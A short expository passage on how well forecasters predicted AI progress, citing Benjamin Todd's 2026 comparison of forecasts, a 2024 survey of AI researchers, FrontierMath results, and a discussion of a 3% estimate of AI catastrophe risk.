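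In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes a newsletter about AGI, compared earlier forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026.

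Todd made the same mistake when he predicted in 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September. But most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have had large effects on GDP or employment, so it doesn't follow that everything will happen sooner than the experts say.

Young reached his own 3% estimate of AI risk by moving it towards the superforecasters' median. Their poor record on the pace of AI is a reason to rely on them less, especially if their low risk estimates assumed slow progress, but it doesn't show that 3% was too low. Forecasters can check a prediction about a maths test within a year or two, but they have no comparable record of predicting whether AI will cause a catastrophe.
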